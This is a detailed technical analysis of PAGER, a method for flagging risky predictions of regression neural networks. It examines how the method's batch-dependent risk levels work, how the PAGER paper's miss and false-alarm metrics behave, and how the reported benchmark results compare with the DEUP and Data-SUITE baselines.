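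If PAGER instead cut non-conformity once across the whole batch, the number of inputs at each level would depend on how closely the two scores agreed. If both scores ranked the inputs in the same order, there would be 400 ID inputs, 800 at low risk, none at moderate risk and 400 at high risk. If one order were the reverse of the other, there would be 1,200 at low risk, 400 at moderate risk and none at the other two levels.

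The algorithm listings cover the scores but not the sorting step, but results in the paper's first version are consistent with the fixed sizes. For one test on Boston house prices, that version reports the share of inputs in the two safest levels that had large errors and the share in the two riskiest levels that had small errors. For PAGER with Score 1, the shares are 1.05% and 3.51%, which match 1 input in 95 and 2 in 57. The shares for DEUP and Data-SUITE, which the paper uses for comparison, also match whole numbers of inputs out of 95 and 57. These group sizes are exactly five eighths and three eighths of 152, as 1,000 and 600 are of 1,600. If the cuts had been made across the whole batch, the two safest levels could have held anywhere from half to three quarters of the inputs.

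### Levels that depend on the batch

Because the size of each level is fixed, an input's level depends on how it compares with the rest of the batch. PAGER would label 100 of 1,600 inputs high risk even if the model predicted all 1,600 almost perfectly. It would label 300 in-distribution (ID) even if all 1,600 came from outside the input space, as when the power plant's new thermometer reports in kelvin, so the level's name can be misleading.

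An input's level can also change with the other inputs in its batch. Suppose its uncertainty is 2 megawatts. If the other uncertainties are all between 0.1 and 1, the input has the highest uncertainty in the batch and is rated moderate or high risk. If they are all between 3 and 10, it has the lowest and is rated ID or low risk. Its expected error is the same in both batches, because neither the input nor the network has changed.

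The sizes of the risk levels also limit how accurate the alarms can be, even if the ranking is perfect. Suppose an engineer checks all 600 inputs at moderate or high risk. If 800 of the 1,600 predictions are failures, at least 200 failures go unchecked. If only 20 are failures, at least 580 of the checks are unnecessary.

Thiagarajan and colleagues assume that a typical test set mixes inputs close to the training data with out-of-support and possibly out-of-distribution ones. They say that without such a mixture, PAGER can still find groups of increasing expected risk. If so, the order of the levels still holds, which is enough for some purposes. For example, an engineer who can repeat only 100 of 1,600 simulations needs to know which 100 are the riskiest, whatever their absolute error.

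Other uses require levels with a fixed meaning. The paper presents its cut-offs only as a demonstration that users can adapt. One way to adapt them is to run the network on held-out inputs that resemble the training data, then keep the resulting cut-offs fixed for later batches. PAGER uses five cut-offs, two for uncertainty and one for non-conformity in each of the three uncertainty bins. This approach requires no labels, and it could rate a whole batch as high risk if every input were unlike the training data. But on average, about 6% of the inputs in a batch that resembles the training data would still be rated high risk and 31% moderate risk, however accurate the model was.

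A user would need labelled examples to tie the levels to the size of the error, including some examples from the unfamiliar regions where the alarms matter most. PAGER would then lose an advantage, which is that its scores need no calibration data. The stored numbers would also apply only to one trained network with one set of references and training examples, so they would have to change after retraining.

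Stored cut-offs seem unavoidable if inputs arrive one at a time, because a single input has no percentile. LLNL describes PAGER as detecting failures "on the fly" and compares the task to an airport scanner that must check each bag before the next one arrives. In the laboratory's physics simulations, where inputs also arrive one at a time, percentiles of recent inputs could replace stored cut-offs, but they would adapt to gradual drift. If the simulation moved slowly into a region where the network's predictions are wrong, the recent inputs would all have high scores, so most would no longer stand out.

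### What reverse anchoring can detect where there are no data

Reverse anchoring uses the true values of training examples only, so in the parabola example it cannot reveal the drop in the target at x = 2.5, and neither can an ensemble's spread. An alarm there would reflect only the input's position and the network's behaviour.

Reverse anchoring can detect when a pair of reference and difference is unlike those in training. Suppose the training inputs cover the range from 0 to 5 except for a gap between 2.25 and 3.01. With 2.5 as the reference, the differences to the training inputs run from −2.5 to 2.5. Such differences were common in training, as were references just below and just above the gap. The network only has to interpolate, so it may well recover the training targets and give a low Score 1. With 8 as the reference, the differences run from −8 to −3. The reference and all the differences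 below −5 are new, so Score 1 is likely to be much higher. This suggests that reverse anchoring should detect inputs beyond the edge of the data more easily than inputs in a narrow gap.

Thiagarajan and colleagues report that PAGER placed the inputs between 2.2 and 2.7 at moderate risk, although they describe the uncertainty there as low. Under the rules in the table, an input is at moderate risk only if its uncertainty is above the lowest quarter of the batch. The uncertainty must therefore have been low relative to the error but not to the other test inputs.

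The scores also depend on the network's failure to learn anchoring perfectly. A network could, for example, always add the two entries of the pair and apply some function g to the sum. In forward anchoring the sum is always x, so every reference would give the prediction g(x) and the uncertainty would be zero everywhere. In reverse anchoring the sum is always r, so the network would return g(r) and Score 1 would be the largest training error, the same for every test input. Both scores would be useless for ranking, even though g could be badly wrong outside the training data. PAGER works because real networks learn this consistency only near the pairs they were trained on. How quickly the consistency breaks down elsewhere depends on the network's design and training, and need not match how quickly the error grows.

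### Adding an anchored head to an existing network

An ordinary network cannot process the pairs, so PAGER in its basic form requires training with anchoring from the start. This is a problem for regression models already in use, because retraining one with anchoring would produce a different network with its own errors, and PAGER's scores would describe that new network.

The PAGER paper therefore also covers a variant with an anchored head. The existing network is frozen, which means that its weights no longer change, and serves only to turn each input into a feature vector g(x). A small new network, the head, then learns to predict the target from the pair

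[g(r), g(x) − g(r)]

Only the head needs training, which takes far less computation than training the whole network. The risk levels describe the head's predictions, so a user should either use the head's mean as the prediction or check that the head's errors resemble those of the original output. Like density scores in feature space, neither PAGER score can distinguish a new input from a training example if the frozen network gives both inputs the same feature vector.

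*Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) uses a similar arrangement for another reason. Graphs can differ in their number of nodes, so subtracting one molecule or road network from another is not straightforward. The paper offers three places to apply anchoring inside the network, each introducing a different amount of variation. One is the readout, the step that merges the features of all the nodes into a single vector. Like the anchored head, this version works with an already trained network.

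Anchored training is also used for image classification, for which Narayanaswamy (2024) released the open-source software *Anchoring*. *On the Use of Anchoring for Training Vision Models* (2024) reports that anchored training can make a network more likely to learn "undesirable shortcuts", which limit how well it generalises, and proposes a change to the training to counter this. Such shortcuts could also matter for PAGER, because both of its scores assume that the network makes proper use of the reference and the difference. If a regression network learned to fit its training pairs by a shortcut, both scores could be misleading.

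## How are missed failures and false alarms counted?

To test PAGER, the experimenter gives it inputs but withholds their true values. After PAGER sorts the inputs, the experimenter calculates the actual errors and checks whether PAGER assigned the inputs with large errors to the higher risk levels. Thiagarajan and colleagues propose four metrics for this check, and lower values are better for all four.

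- FN, for false negatives, is the share of inputs at the ID and low-risk levels whose error is among the largest fifth in the test set.
- FP, for false positives, is the share of inputs at the moderate- and high-risk levels whose error is among the smallest fifth.
- C_low is the 90th percentile of error at the ID level divided by the 10th percentile at the low-risk level.
- C_high is the same ratio for the moderate- and high-risk levels.

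Lahlou and colleagues judged DEUP by its rank correlation with the actual loss over a whole test set, and Seedat and colleagues reported the average error of the most inconsistent inputs. Thiagarajan and colleagues object that neither number measures how a detector behaves at each level of risk. They consider false negatives (FN) their most important metric when a missed failure has serious consequences.

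The definitions of missed failures and false alarms refer to "true risk", but a test set usually has only one true value per input. The calculation has to use the error instead, so chance affects the results. If a model were perfect and the noise were the same everywhere, the largest errors would fall on random inputs, and even the best possible detector would have an FN of about 20%.

### A share of the safe inputs or a share of the failures

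The paper describes FN as the ratio of inputs at the two safer levels that "actually have high true risk". This makes clear which inputs count as misses, but is less clear about whether to divide them by the number of inputs at the two safer levels or, as in the usual false negative rate, by the number of large errors. The paper does not work out what each reading implies, but the level sizes are enough to do so. Of 1,600 inputs, 1,000 are at the two safer levels and 320 have large errors.

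| | FN as a share of the safer levels | FN as a share of the large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Misses if FN is 10% | 100 | 32 |
| Large errors detected if FN is 10% | 220 of 320 (69%) | 288 of 320 (90%) |
| FN if the sorting is random | 20% | 62.5% |
| Highest possible FN | 32% | 100% |

The published results fit the first column. In Kinematics, a dataset that simulates the movement of a robot arm, 400 test inputs would include 250 at the safer levels and 80 with large errors. The reported FN values of 6.4%, 17.6% and 18.4% correspond to exactly 16, 44 and 46 inputs out of 250. None is a multiple of 1.25%, as a share of 80 inputs would have to be. In one of the tests on Boston house prices, the FN values of 6.25%, 7.29%, 11.46% and 17.71% match 6, 7, 11 and 17 inputs out of 96. Most of the FP values in that test match whole numbers out of 58, the number of inputs at the two riskier levels, but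 one (9.07%) does not.

An FN of 10% therefore means that one in ten of the inputs rated safe has a large error. The detector missed 31% of all large errors, about half the 62.5% that random sorting would miss. Reading the 10% as the usual false negative rate would wrongly suggest that the detector caught 90% of the large errors.

Random sorting also gives an FP of 20%, or 120 of the 600 inputs at the two riskier levels. The highest possible FP is 53%, which occurs if all 320 inputs with the smallest errors are at those levels.

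Neither metric counts the 960 inputs with errors in the middle three fifths. The two riskier levels always hold 600 inputs, so a detector with an FN and an FP of zero would flag all 320 inputs with large errors and 280 with middling errors. Whether those 280 alarms are justified depends on how much error the application tolerates, which the metrics do not use.

FN also gives every large error the same weight. Suppose an engineer cares only about the worst 1% of errors, or 16 of the 1,600. The 100 misses that produce an FN of 10% could include all 16 or none of them.

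### Confusion ratios for levels that do not differ

C_low and C_high are meant to measure how much the errors at neighbouring levels overlap. If the errors at one level are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and those at the next between 5 and 6, the ratio is 0.9/5.1, or 0.18. Any value below 1 means 90% of the errors at the safer level are smaller than 90% of those at the riskier one.

What the ratio would be for two levels with no difference at all is less obvious. Suppose the errors at both follow the same bell curve around zero, with standard deviation s. Ignoring their signs, 90% of the errors are below 1.645s and 10% are below 0.126s. The ratio is

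1.645s / 0.126s ≈ 13.1

for any s. A detector that split inputs between the two levels by tossing a coin would score about 13, and many of the ratios in the PAGER paper are close to this value.

This chance level depends on the error distribution. It is 9 if the absolute errors are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and 22 if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve. Using squared errors instead of absolute ones would change the 13 to 171. A ratio of 15 could thus mean some separation on one dataset and none on another. The simplest way to find the right baseline is to shuffle the inputs randomly between the two levels and recalculate the ratio.

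If the errors at the riskier level have a distribution of the same shape but are k times as large, the ratio is 13/k, which is 6.5 for errors twice as large and still 1.3 for errors ten times as large. It is above 1 even then because a model without a consistent bias gets some predictions almost right by luck, even where its typical error is large, and these predictions determine the 10th percentile.

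The ratio therefore gives a detector a much better score when the model's errors at the riskier level come mostly from bias than when they come from noise, even if the mean squared error is the same. Suppose the errors at the safer level have a standard deviation of 1 and the mean squared error at the riskier level is 10. If the model overpredicts by 3 on average at the riskier level, with a standard deviation of 1 around that, hardly any of its predictions there are right by luck and the ratio is 0.96. If it has no bias there but a standard deviation of 3.16, the ratio is 4.1.

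Lucky predictions also make the ratio unstable. If the 10th percentile at the riskier level falls from 0.02 to 0.01 megawatts, the ratio doubles, although the power plant's operators would not notice the difference. With 100 inputs at each level and bell-curve errors, chance alone changes the ratio by about 30%, so levels that do not differ could easily give 9 or 17 instead of 13. On the Boston house prices, the high-risk level holds only about 10 inputs, so its 10th percentile is close to its smallest error.

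No such ratio exists for the boundary between low and moderate risk, where a user would most likely stop trusting the predictions. FN and FP test this boundary, but they don't account for the order of the levels on either side of it, so moving a large error from the low-risk level to the ID level leaves FN unchanged.

### Ten predictions and two detectors

Other measures use the order in which a detector ranks the inputs, without dividing them into levels. A small example shows how much these measures can disagree. Suppose the power plant's model makes predictions for ten days. The first row of the table gives the error for each day, and the other rows show how two detectors rank the days, where 1 is the riskiest.

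| Error (megawatts) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 14 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in A's ranking | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Place in B's ranking | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

Detector A puts nine of the ten days in the right order but places the worst day in the middle. Detector B identifies the two worst days but ranks the other eight in reverse order.

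If d is the difference between a day's place in a detector's ranking and its place in the ranking by actual error, and there are n days without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 30 for A and 168 for B, which gives correlations of 0.82 and −0.02. By this measure B is no better than a random ranking, although it found both of the days an operator would most want to know about. Spearman's correlation gives the order of the days with errors of 1 and 2 as much weight as the order of the days with errors of 14 and 50.

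Once someone has set a tolerance, the AUROC can compare failures with acceptable predictions, as it did unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones. A tolerance of 10 megawatts gives two failures and eight acceptable predictions, which form 16 pairs. A ranks the failure as riskier in 12 of the pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. B does so in all 16, so its AUROC is 1.

The result reverses with a tolerance of 6.5 megawatts, which makes four days failures. A gets 22 of 24 pairs right, for an AUROC of 0.92. B gets 12 right, for an AUROC of 0.50, the same as random guessing. Reporting the AUROC at only one tolerance can therefore favour either detector. Once an error exceeds the tolerance, its size no longer affects the AUROC. If the error of 50 were 500, both the AUROC and Spearman's correlation would stay the same.

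PAGER's metrics give a different result. When the four riskiest days are flagged, which is close to the share that PAGER flags, A leaves one of the two largest errors among the six unflagged days, for an FN of 17%. It flags neither of the days with the two smallest errors, so its FP is 0%. B has an FN of 0%, but its FP is 50% because two of its four alarms fall on the days with the smallest errors. B is better if misses are costly, but A may be preferable if every alarm shuts down a turbine.

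### Removing the riskiest inputs

A sparsification curve shows the average error on the remaining inputs as a user discards the riskiest ones one by one. A risk-coverage curve is the same curve with the horizontal axis reversed, because coverage, or the prediction rate, is the share of inputs on which the model still gives an answer. The table shows some points on the curves for the ten days.

| Days kept | Average error, A | Average error, B | Average error, perfect ranking |
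|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 8 | 9.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

B is the better choice for an operator who can discard two predictions, where it does as well as a perfect ranking, and A is better for one who can discard seven. Discarding five with A is worse than having no detector, because the worst day is among the five that remain and the average error rises from 10 to 12.

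Researchers often reduce the curve to one number by averaging all its points. This gives 6.9 for A, 6.6 for B, 3.8 for a perfect ranking and 10 for a random one. A detector's average minus that of a perfect ranking, often called the sparsification error, is 3.2 for A and 2.8 for B. The detectors look about equally good by these measures, although at most points on the curve one is far better than the other.

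Unlike a sparsification curve, an error-retention curve counts the error of each discarded prediction as zero, as if a correct answer had replaced it, and always divides the total error by all ten days. The average over the curve's points is 4.8 for A, 3.5 for B, 2.7 for a perfect ranking and 5.5 for a random one. The gap between the detectors is much wider than with the sparsification curve. There, the last remaining day counts as much as all ten days together, so ranking an error of 8 as the safest worsens B's score considerably. In the error-retention curve, that error adds only 0.8 at the last point.

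The choice between the two curves depends on what happens to a rejected input. In LLNL's physics simulation, the full physics code recalculates every flagged step, so the error-retention curve describes the quality of the final result. If rejected inputs get no answer, users see only the remaining predictions, and the sparsification curve better describes the quality of what they see.

Gustafsson and colleagues apply the same idea to prediction intervals. They choose one cut-off, then report the prediction rate and the interval coverage of the accepted predictions. Readers need both numbers because a detector could reach the target coverage by accepting only a few easy inputs.

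### The model's accuracy and the detector's ranking

Both curves depend on the model's accuracy as well as on how well the detector ranks its errors. If a better model halved every error in the example and A's ranking stayed the same, A's error-retention score would fall from 4.8 to 2.4. That is lower than B's score of 3.5 on the original model, even though A would still place the worst day in the middle. Including the model's accuracy makes sense for choosing a complete system but is misleading for comparing detectors. PAGER requires an anchored network, whose errors may differ from those of an ordinary one, so a fair comparison requires reporting which network each detector was applied to.

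The same problem appears in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data* (Lakara, Seth and colleagues, 2021), which used boosted trees, not deep networks, to forecast temperatures. When predictions were ranked by total variance, the area under the error-retention curve was 1.89 for a single model and 1.27 for an ensemble of ten. The ensemble may have ranked its errors better, predicted more accurately, or both, and the area alone doesn't show which.

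In their results, two measures also favour different uncertainty scores. Besides the area, they used F1@95, which is the F1 score from accepting the 95% of predictions with the lowest uncertainty, and which requires a tolerance. Of four standard uncertainty scores for the ensemble, the one that compares the members' predicted distributions had the best area, at 1.23, but the worst F1@95, at 0.655. Total variance had the best F1@95, at 0.658, which is only 0.003 higher. Any two detectors that each accept 95% of the predictions must have at least 90% of all predictions in common, so their F1@95 scores can't differ much.

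F1 can be higher when every input is accepted than when the riskiest are rejected, as in the density tests on materials. With a tolerance of 10 megawatts, accepting all ten of the power plant's days gives an F1 of 0.89, while accepting only the eight days A ranks safest gives 0.88.

Lakara and colleagues propose a score of their own, LL-FU, which reached an area of 0.58 for the ensemble, less than half the area of any standard score. Its formula is

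max(0, ½ log(2πσ²)) + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)

where μ and σ² are the predicted mean and variance. The paper calls x a prediction. But if x were the predicted mean, the second term would be zero and the score would depend only on the variance. For a single model, it could then hardly do much better than ranking by variance, yet its area was 0.77 and that of the variance was 1.89. The likeliest explanation is that x is the true temperature. In that case, the score contains the squared error it is supposed to predict, and nobody could calculate it before the true temperature was known. A retention curve gives no warning of this, because the experimenter draws it after the true values have arrived.

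### Right order, wrong size

Spearman's correlation, the AUROC and all these curves depend only on the order of the scores. Lakara and colleagues object that error-retention curves therefore do not reflect the size of the estimated uncertainty.

The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) measures size instead. It sorts the test inputs by predicted variance and divides them into groups. In each group, it compares the typical error, RMSE, with the typical predicted uncertainty, RMV:

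ENCE = average over the groups of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

Here RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error and RMV is the square root of the mean predicted variance. On the weather data, ENCE was 3.55 for the single model and 1.08 for the ensemble. ENCE can exceed 1 only if the typical error is more than twice the predicted uncertainty in at least one group, so even the ensemble was overconfident for some inputs.

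A perfect ENCE does not imply a useful ranking. If a model gave every input the same uncertainty and this matched its overall error, ENCE would be zero, but the uncertainty could not separate safe inputs from risky ones. Lakara and colleagues therefore combine ENCE with C_v, the standard deviation of the predicted uncertainties divided by their mean:

LENCE = log(ENCE + 1/C_v)

LENCE penalises a model whose uncertainties are all alike. The ensemble had the better LENCE, 1.30 compared with 1.68, even though its uncertainties varied less than the single model's. A reader cannot tell from this combined number alone whether a poor result comes from uncertainties that are the wrong size or ones that hardly vary.

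*Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* reports both properties separately for ensembles of five networks. It measures errors in powers of ten and uses the Pearson correlation, which ignores scale, as Spearman's does, and equals 1 when uncertainty and error lie on a rising straight line. On one dataset, an ensemble that follows the chemistry through time in a compressed form had an average uncertainty of 0.82, close to its average error of 0.78, but uncertainty and error had a correlation of only 0.28. On another dataset, an ensemble of plain networks had an average uncertainty of 0.11, about twice its average error of 0.05, but the correlation was 0.80. The second ensemble's uncertainty would make the better failure detector, even though it overestimates the error on average.

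### When failures are rare

The chemistry comparison also measures recall at each flagged share. The researchers flag a growing share of the predictions, most uncertain first, and record how many of the catastrophic errors (the worst 1%) are among them. Flagging 20% of the predictions at random would find 20% of these errors. For the two fully connected designs, the ensembles found more than 80% while flagging less than 20%, on all four datasets. The two designs that use a compressed form had to flag far more to find as many.

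The share of predictions flagged at a given recall determines how much extra computing time that recall requires, because the slow numerical solver must redo each flagged prediction. If a network takes 1% of the solver's time, using it for everything is 100 times faster. If the solver also has to redo a fifth of the predictions, the total time rises from 1% to 21%, and the speedup falls to less than five times.

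Recall does not show how many alarms are correct. Out of 10,000 predictions, 100 have an error in the worst 1%. A detector that finds 80 of them by flagging 2,000 predictions is right in 4% of its alarms. This share is its precision, and it depends strongly on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are failures. If b is the base rate, r is the recall and a is the share of acceptable predictions that the detector flags, then

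precision = r b / (r b + a (1 − b))

Suppose a detector flags 90% of failures and 10% of acceptable predictions. If its scores for both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.97, which most papers would present as an excellent result. The table shows how this detector performs as failures become rarer.

| Failures in 10,000 predictions | Failures flagged | Acceptable predictions flagged | Precision |
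|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 500 | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

The detector separates failures from acceptable predictions equally well in every row, so its recall and AUROC don't change. But more than two thirds of its alarms are correct in the first row, while in the last row an engineer would investigate about 112 alarms for each real failure. PAGER's FN and FP cannot measure this decline because they always treat one fifth of the test set as large errors, which is the base rate in the first row.

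Rare failures also make a detector harder to test. If its true recall is 80% and the test set contains 100 failures, the measured recall has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 10 failures, the standard error is 13 points, which is too large to distinguish a detector that misses 10% of failures from one that misses 30%. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random test set would need about 100,000 labelled inputs to include 100 failures.

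## How well did PAGER do in its authors' tests?

Thiagarajan and colleagues compared PAGER with DEUP and Data-SUITE on tabular and image data, usually after withholding part of the target range from training. On tabular data, PAGER with Score 1 had the lowest FN in 15 of 16 tests and the lowest FP in 15 of 16. But its lead varied from test to test, and the experimental design probably favours this kind of detector.

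### The datasets and the withheld targets

The simplest tests use four functions of one variable: the parabola with the drop, a sine wave, the Ackley function (a standard test function with many small dips) and a product of sines and cosines that oscillates quickly. The researchers tested each at 200 evenly spaced points.

The tests use nine tabular benchmarks, with between 2 and 32,000 features. Camel and Levy are two-variable mathematical functions with several peaks and valleys. Kinematics and Puma simulate robot arms. The others concern Boston house prices, the control of an F-16's ailerons, airfoil noise, nitrogen dioxide (NO2) and interactions between drugs and their target proteins. A tenth dataset, SkillCraft, describes players of a strategy game.

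In most tests, the researchers withheld training examples according to their target values. The "gaps" version left out targets between the 30th and 60th percentiles, and the "tails" version left out the highest 30%. The test set covered the whole range in both versions. In the tails version, a power plant model would be trained only on days of low and medium output, then tested on days of high output too.

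SkillCraft has a more natural shift, because the researchers trained on players from some leagues and tested on players from others. For the drug data, the paper's first version describes a shift between periods of observation, but the conference version lists the same results under gaps. A shift over time would be closer to the conditions in which models are used.

The three image tasks are counting cells, estimating the angle of a chair, and estimating how far a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection has been rotated. For the rotation task, the network trained on photographs rotated by 0 to 45 or 70 to 90 degrees, and the test photographs were rotated by anywhere from 0 to 90 degrees.

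### Misses and false alarms

The table gives FN and FP in per cent for PAGER with Score 1. The last column compares PAGER's FN with that of the better baseline in each test. Random sorting would give about 20% for both FN and FP.

| Test | FN, PAGER | FN, DEUP | FN, Data-SUITE | FP, PAGER | FP, DEUP | FP, Data-SUITE | Change in FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel, gaps | 12.15 | 15.79 | 21.74 | 3.36 | 17.48 | 15.74 | −23% |
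| Levy, gaps | 10.9 | 9.25 | 19.69 | 5.04 | 10.04 | 15.32 | +18% |
| Kinematics, gaps | 6.4 | 17.6 | 18.4 | 12.0 | 18.67 | 10.67 | −64% |
| Puma, gaps | 10.4 | 13.2 | 16.8 | 9.67 | 12.0 | 17.33 | −21% |
| Boston, gaps | 6.25 | 11.46 | 17.71 | 8.62 | 10.34 | 12.07 | −45% |
| Ailerons, gaps | 0.9 | 14.4 | 11.2 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | −92% |
| Camel, tails | 0.0 | 10.53 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 9.5 | 3.83 | −100% |
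| Levy, tails | 4.56 | 7.34 | 9.21 | 1.68 | 7.35 | 6.38 | −38% |
| Kinematics, tails | 8.0 | 14.4 | 17.6 | 6.33 | 13.0 | 24.0 | −44% |
| Puma, tails | 8.8 | 16.8 | 22.4 | 13.33 | 14.67 | 26.67 | −48% |
| Boston, tails | 1.05 | 2.11 | 17.89 | 3.51 | 8.77 | 19.3 | −50% |
| Ailerons, tails | 9.6 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 0.8 | 12.0 | 12.0 | −45% |
| Airfoil, gaps | 0.75 | 8.81 | 5.95 | 3.56 | 6.24 | 6.35 | −87% |
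| NO2, gaps | 0.0 | 2.27 | 6.58 | 4.18 | 11.79 | 18.33 | −100% |
| SkillCraft | 4.43 | 7.83 | 13.45 | 8.91 | 14.33 | 17.03 | −43% |
| Drug–target | 9.26 | 16.51 | 29.18 | 9.94 | 19.7 | 30.93 | −44% |

If the levels have the fixed sizes worked out earlier, PAGER's FN of 9.26% on the drug data means it caught about 71% of the large errors. DEUP caught about 48% and Data-SUITE about 9%. Random sorting would have caught 37.5%, so Data-SUITE did worse than chance. It also missed more large errors than random sorting would have on Camel with gaps and Puma with tails. Beating Data-SUITE on these datasets is therefore weak evidence for PAGER, and DEUP is the more informative comparison.

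On Levy with gaps, DEUP had fewer misses than PAGER with either score; PAGER with Score 2 had an FN of 10.65%. On Kinematics with gaps, Data-SUITE had fewer false alarms than PAGER with Score 1 and the same number as PAGER with Score 2.

Thiagarajan and colleagues plot the results for the cell and chair images and report that PAGER did better than DEUP on all four metrics. They also show images that PAGER correctly rated high risk, all from parts of the target range missing from the network's training data.

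### Did PAGER halve the number of misses?

The first version of the paper claims an average reduction of about 50% in FN and 56% in FP on the first 12 tests in the table, and the conference version claims more than 50%. These averages combine comparisons with two baselines, DEUP and Data-SUITE. Averaged over the 12 tests, PAGER's FN was 46% lower than DEUP's and 63% lower than Data-SUITE's. The claim is about right as an average over both baselines, but the larger reduction against Data-SUITE, the weaker baseline, raises that average considerably.

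Compared with the better baseline, PAGER cut FN by more than half in five of the 16 tests. It halved FN in another, Boston with tails, but only from two misses to one among 95 inputs. It cut FN by between a third and a half in seven tests and by about a fifth in two. In the remaining test, Levy with gaps, its FN was higher than the baseline's.

The smaller differences could easily be due to chance. On Puma with gaps, 250 of the 400 test inputs are at the two safer levels, so PAGER's 10.4% and DEUP's 13.2% are 26 and 33 misses. If the two counts varied independently, their difference would have a standard deviation of about 7, as large as the difference itself. On Kinematics with gaps, the counts are 16 and 44, a difference unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of test inputs. The consistency across datasets is better evidence than most of the single differences, although the 16 tests are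 not fully independent because six datasets appear twice.

### What each of the two scores contributes

To test whether PAGER needs both scores, Thiagarajan and colleagues also sorted inputs to the four one-variable functions by the anchored network's uncertainty alone and by non-conformity alone.

The table with these results almost certainly has its FN and FP labels the wrong way round. It lists DEUP's 27.13% on the fast oscillation as FP, whereas two other tables in the paper list the same number as FN. Arithmetic also supports the swap. With 200 test points, 125 are at the two safer levels and 75 at the two riskier ones. PAGER's result of 5.6% on the parabola is exactly 7 of 125 but would be 4.2 of 75, so it has to be an FN. The row for PAGER with Score 1 also contains the false alarm figures for Score 2. These are the averages over the four functions after correcting both mistakes:

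| Detector | Average FN | Average FP |
|---|---|---|
| DEUP | 14.1% | 7.5% |
| Anchored uncertainty alone | 9.4% | 5.6% |
| Non-conformity alone | 7.7% | 10.3% |
| PAGER with Score 1 | 4.9% | 3.5% |

The combination is better than either score alone on both metrics, which supports the main idea behind PAGER. But the correction reverses one of the paper's conclusions. Thiagarajan and colleagues write that non-conformity alone keeps false alarms reasonably low but cannot reduce misses. With the corrected labels, non-conformity alone has fewer misses than uncertainty alone but nearly twice as many false alarms.

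The anchored uncertainty, without the non-conformity score, accounts for about half of PAGER's advantage over DEUP in misses. On the sine wave, this uncertainty produced more false alarms than DEUP (4.9% against 3.41%), although the paper describes it as better "in all cases".

On the parabola, the paper's main illustration of why uncertainty is not enough, adding the second score hardly reduced misses (FN), which were 5.95% with uncertainty alone and 5.6% with PAGER. False alarms fell more, from 5.05% to 2.67%. On the fast oscillation, misses fell from 11.8% to 2.4%, while false alarms rose slightly, from 6.01% to 6.67%.

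### The effect of labelled calibration data

DEUP learns from labelled errors, so its results depend on which labels it gets. Extra calibration data cut its FN on the rotated photographs from 14.90% to 4.64%, but cut PAGER's only from 3.34% to 2.59%. The test set holds 10,000 photographs, so about 6,250 would be at the two safer levels. On that estimate, DEUP's misses fell from about 930 to 290 and PAGER's from about 210 to 160.

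PAGER's lead shrank from 11.6 percentage points to 2.1 when DEUP had calibration data. A lack of suitable labels therefore seems to have caused most of DEUP's misses, which is expected when an error predictor has no examples of the errors it will meet. Even so, PAGER without calibration data missed fewer large errors than DEUP with it. This is the paper's strongest practical argument for PAGER when no labels from the unfamiliar range are available, though someone who has such labels has less reason to retrain a network with anchoring.

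The CIFAR-10 results seem to disagree. The ablation table lists 14.9% for DEUP and 3.3% for PAGER as FP, but the calibration table lists 14.90% and 3.34% as FN. The ablation table probably has its labels swapped too, because it puts FP before FN, as the mislabelled table for the four functions does. If so, PAGER's FP on CIFAR-10 is 7.8%, compared with 15.2% for DEUP and 13.7% for anchored uncertainty alone.

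### Training data with errors

In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to a quarter of the training inputs for the four functions. PAGER with Score 1 still had lower FP than both baselines on all four, but it did not always have the lowest rate of misses (FN). Data-SUITE had the lowest FN on the sine wave (2.8%, against 4.8% for PAGER), and DEUP had the lowest on the Ackley function (1.15%, against 1.6% for PAGER). On the fast oscillation, DEUP and PAGER tied at 1.52%.

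Some of these results are surprisingly good. With clean training data, DEUP's FN was 16.57% on the Ackley function and 27.13% on the fast oscillation, so corrupting the data appears to have cut its misses by more than 90% on both. PAGER's FN on the Ackley function fell from 11.6% to 1.6%. Noisy inputs shouldn't make failures so much easier to detect. One possible explanation is that the results depend heavily on the particular network or random noise. If so, small differences between detectors on these functions mean very little.

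### Is Score 2 worth the extra time?

In the first 12 tabular tests, Score 2 had a lower FN (misses) than Score 1 in three, the same FN in two and a higher FN in seven. It had a lower FP (false alarms) in seven. Thiagarajan and colleagues report that Score 2 reduces both, but their results on these tests do not support that for misses.

Score 2 usually separated neighbouring levels better than Score 1, as the researchers intended. Its confusion ratio was lower in 10 of the 12 tests for the ID and low-risk levels, and in 9 of the 12 for the moderate- and high-risk levels.

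The ID and low-risk levels are still hard to tell apart. In the six gap tests, PAGER with Score 1 had a C_low between 12.4 and 14.1, close to the roughly 13 expected by chance if errors follow a bell curve. Score 2 lowered it to between 8.7 and 11.2. The riskier levels separated better, with C_high as low as 1.7 for the ailerons.

The baselines sometimes had better ratios. On Kinematics with gaps, DEUP had the lowest C_low (10.71) and Data-SUITE the lowest C_high (5.97), though PAGER had about a third as many misses as either. These ratios matter to anyone who wants to treat the four levels differently, but not to a user who only needs to know which predictions to trust.

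The researchers also measured the time each method needed for 1,000 inputs from the one-variable functions on a single graphics processor:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| PAGER with Score 1 | 1.55 |
| DEUP | 18.2 |
| Data-SUITE | 29.8 |
| PAGER with Score 2 | 40.9 |

Score 2 takes 26 times as long as Score 1. It gives fewer false alarms in some tests but more misses in others. On these results, Score 1 looks like the better default.

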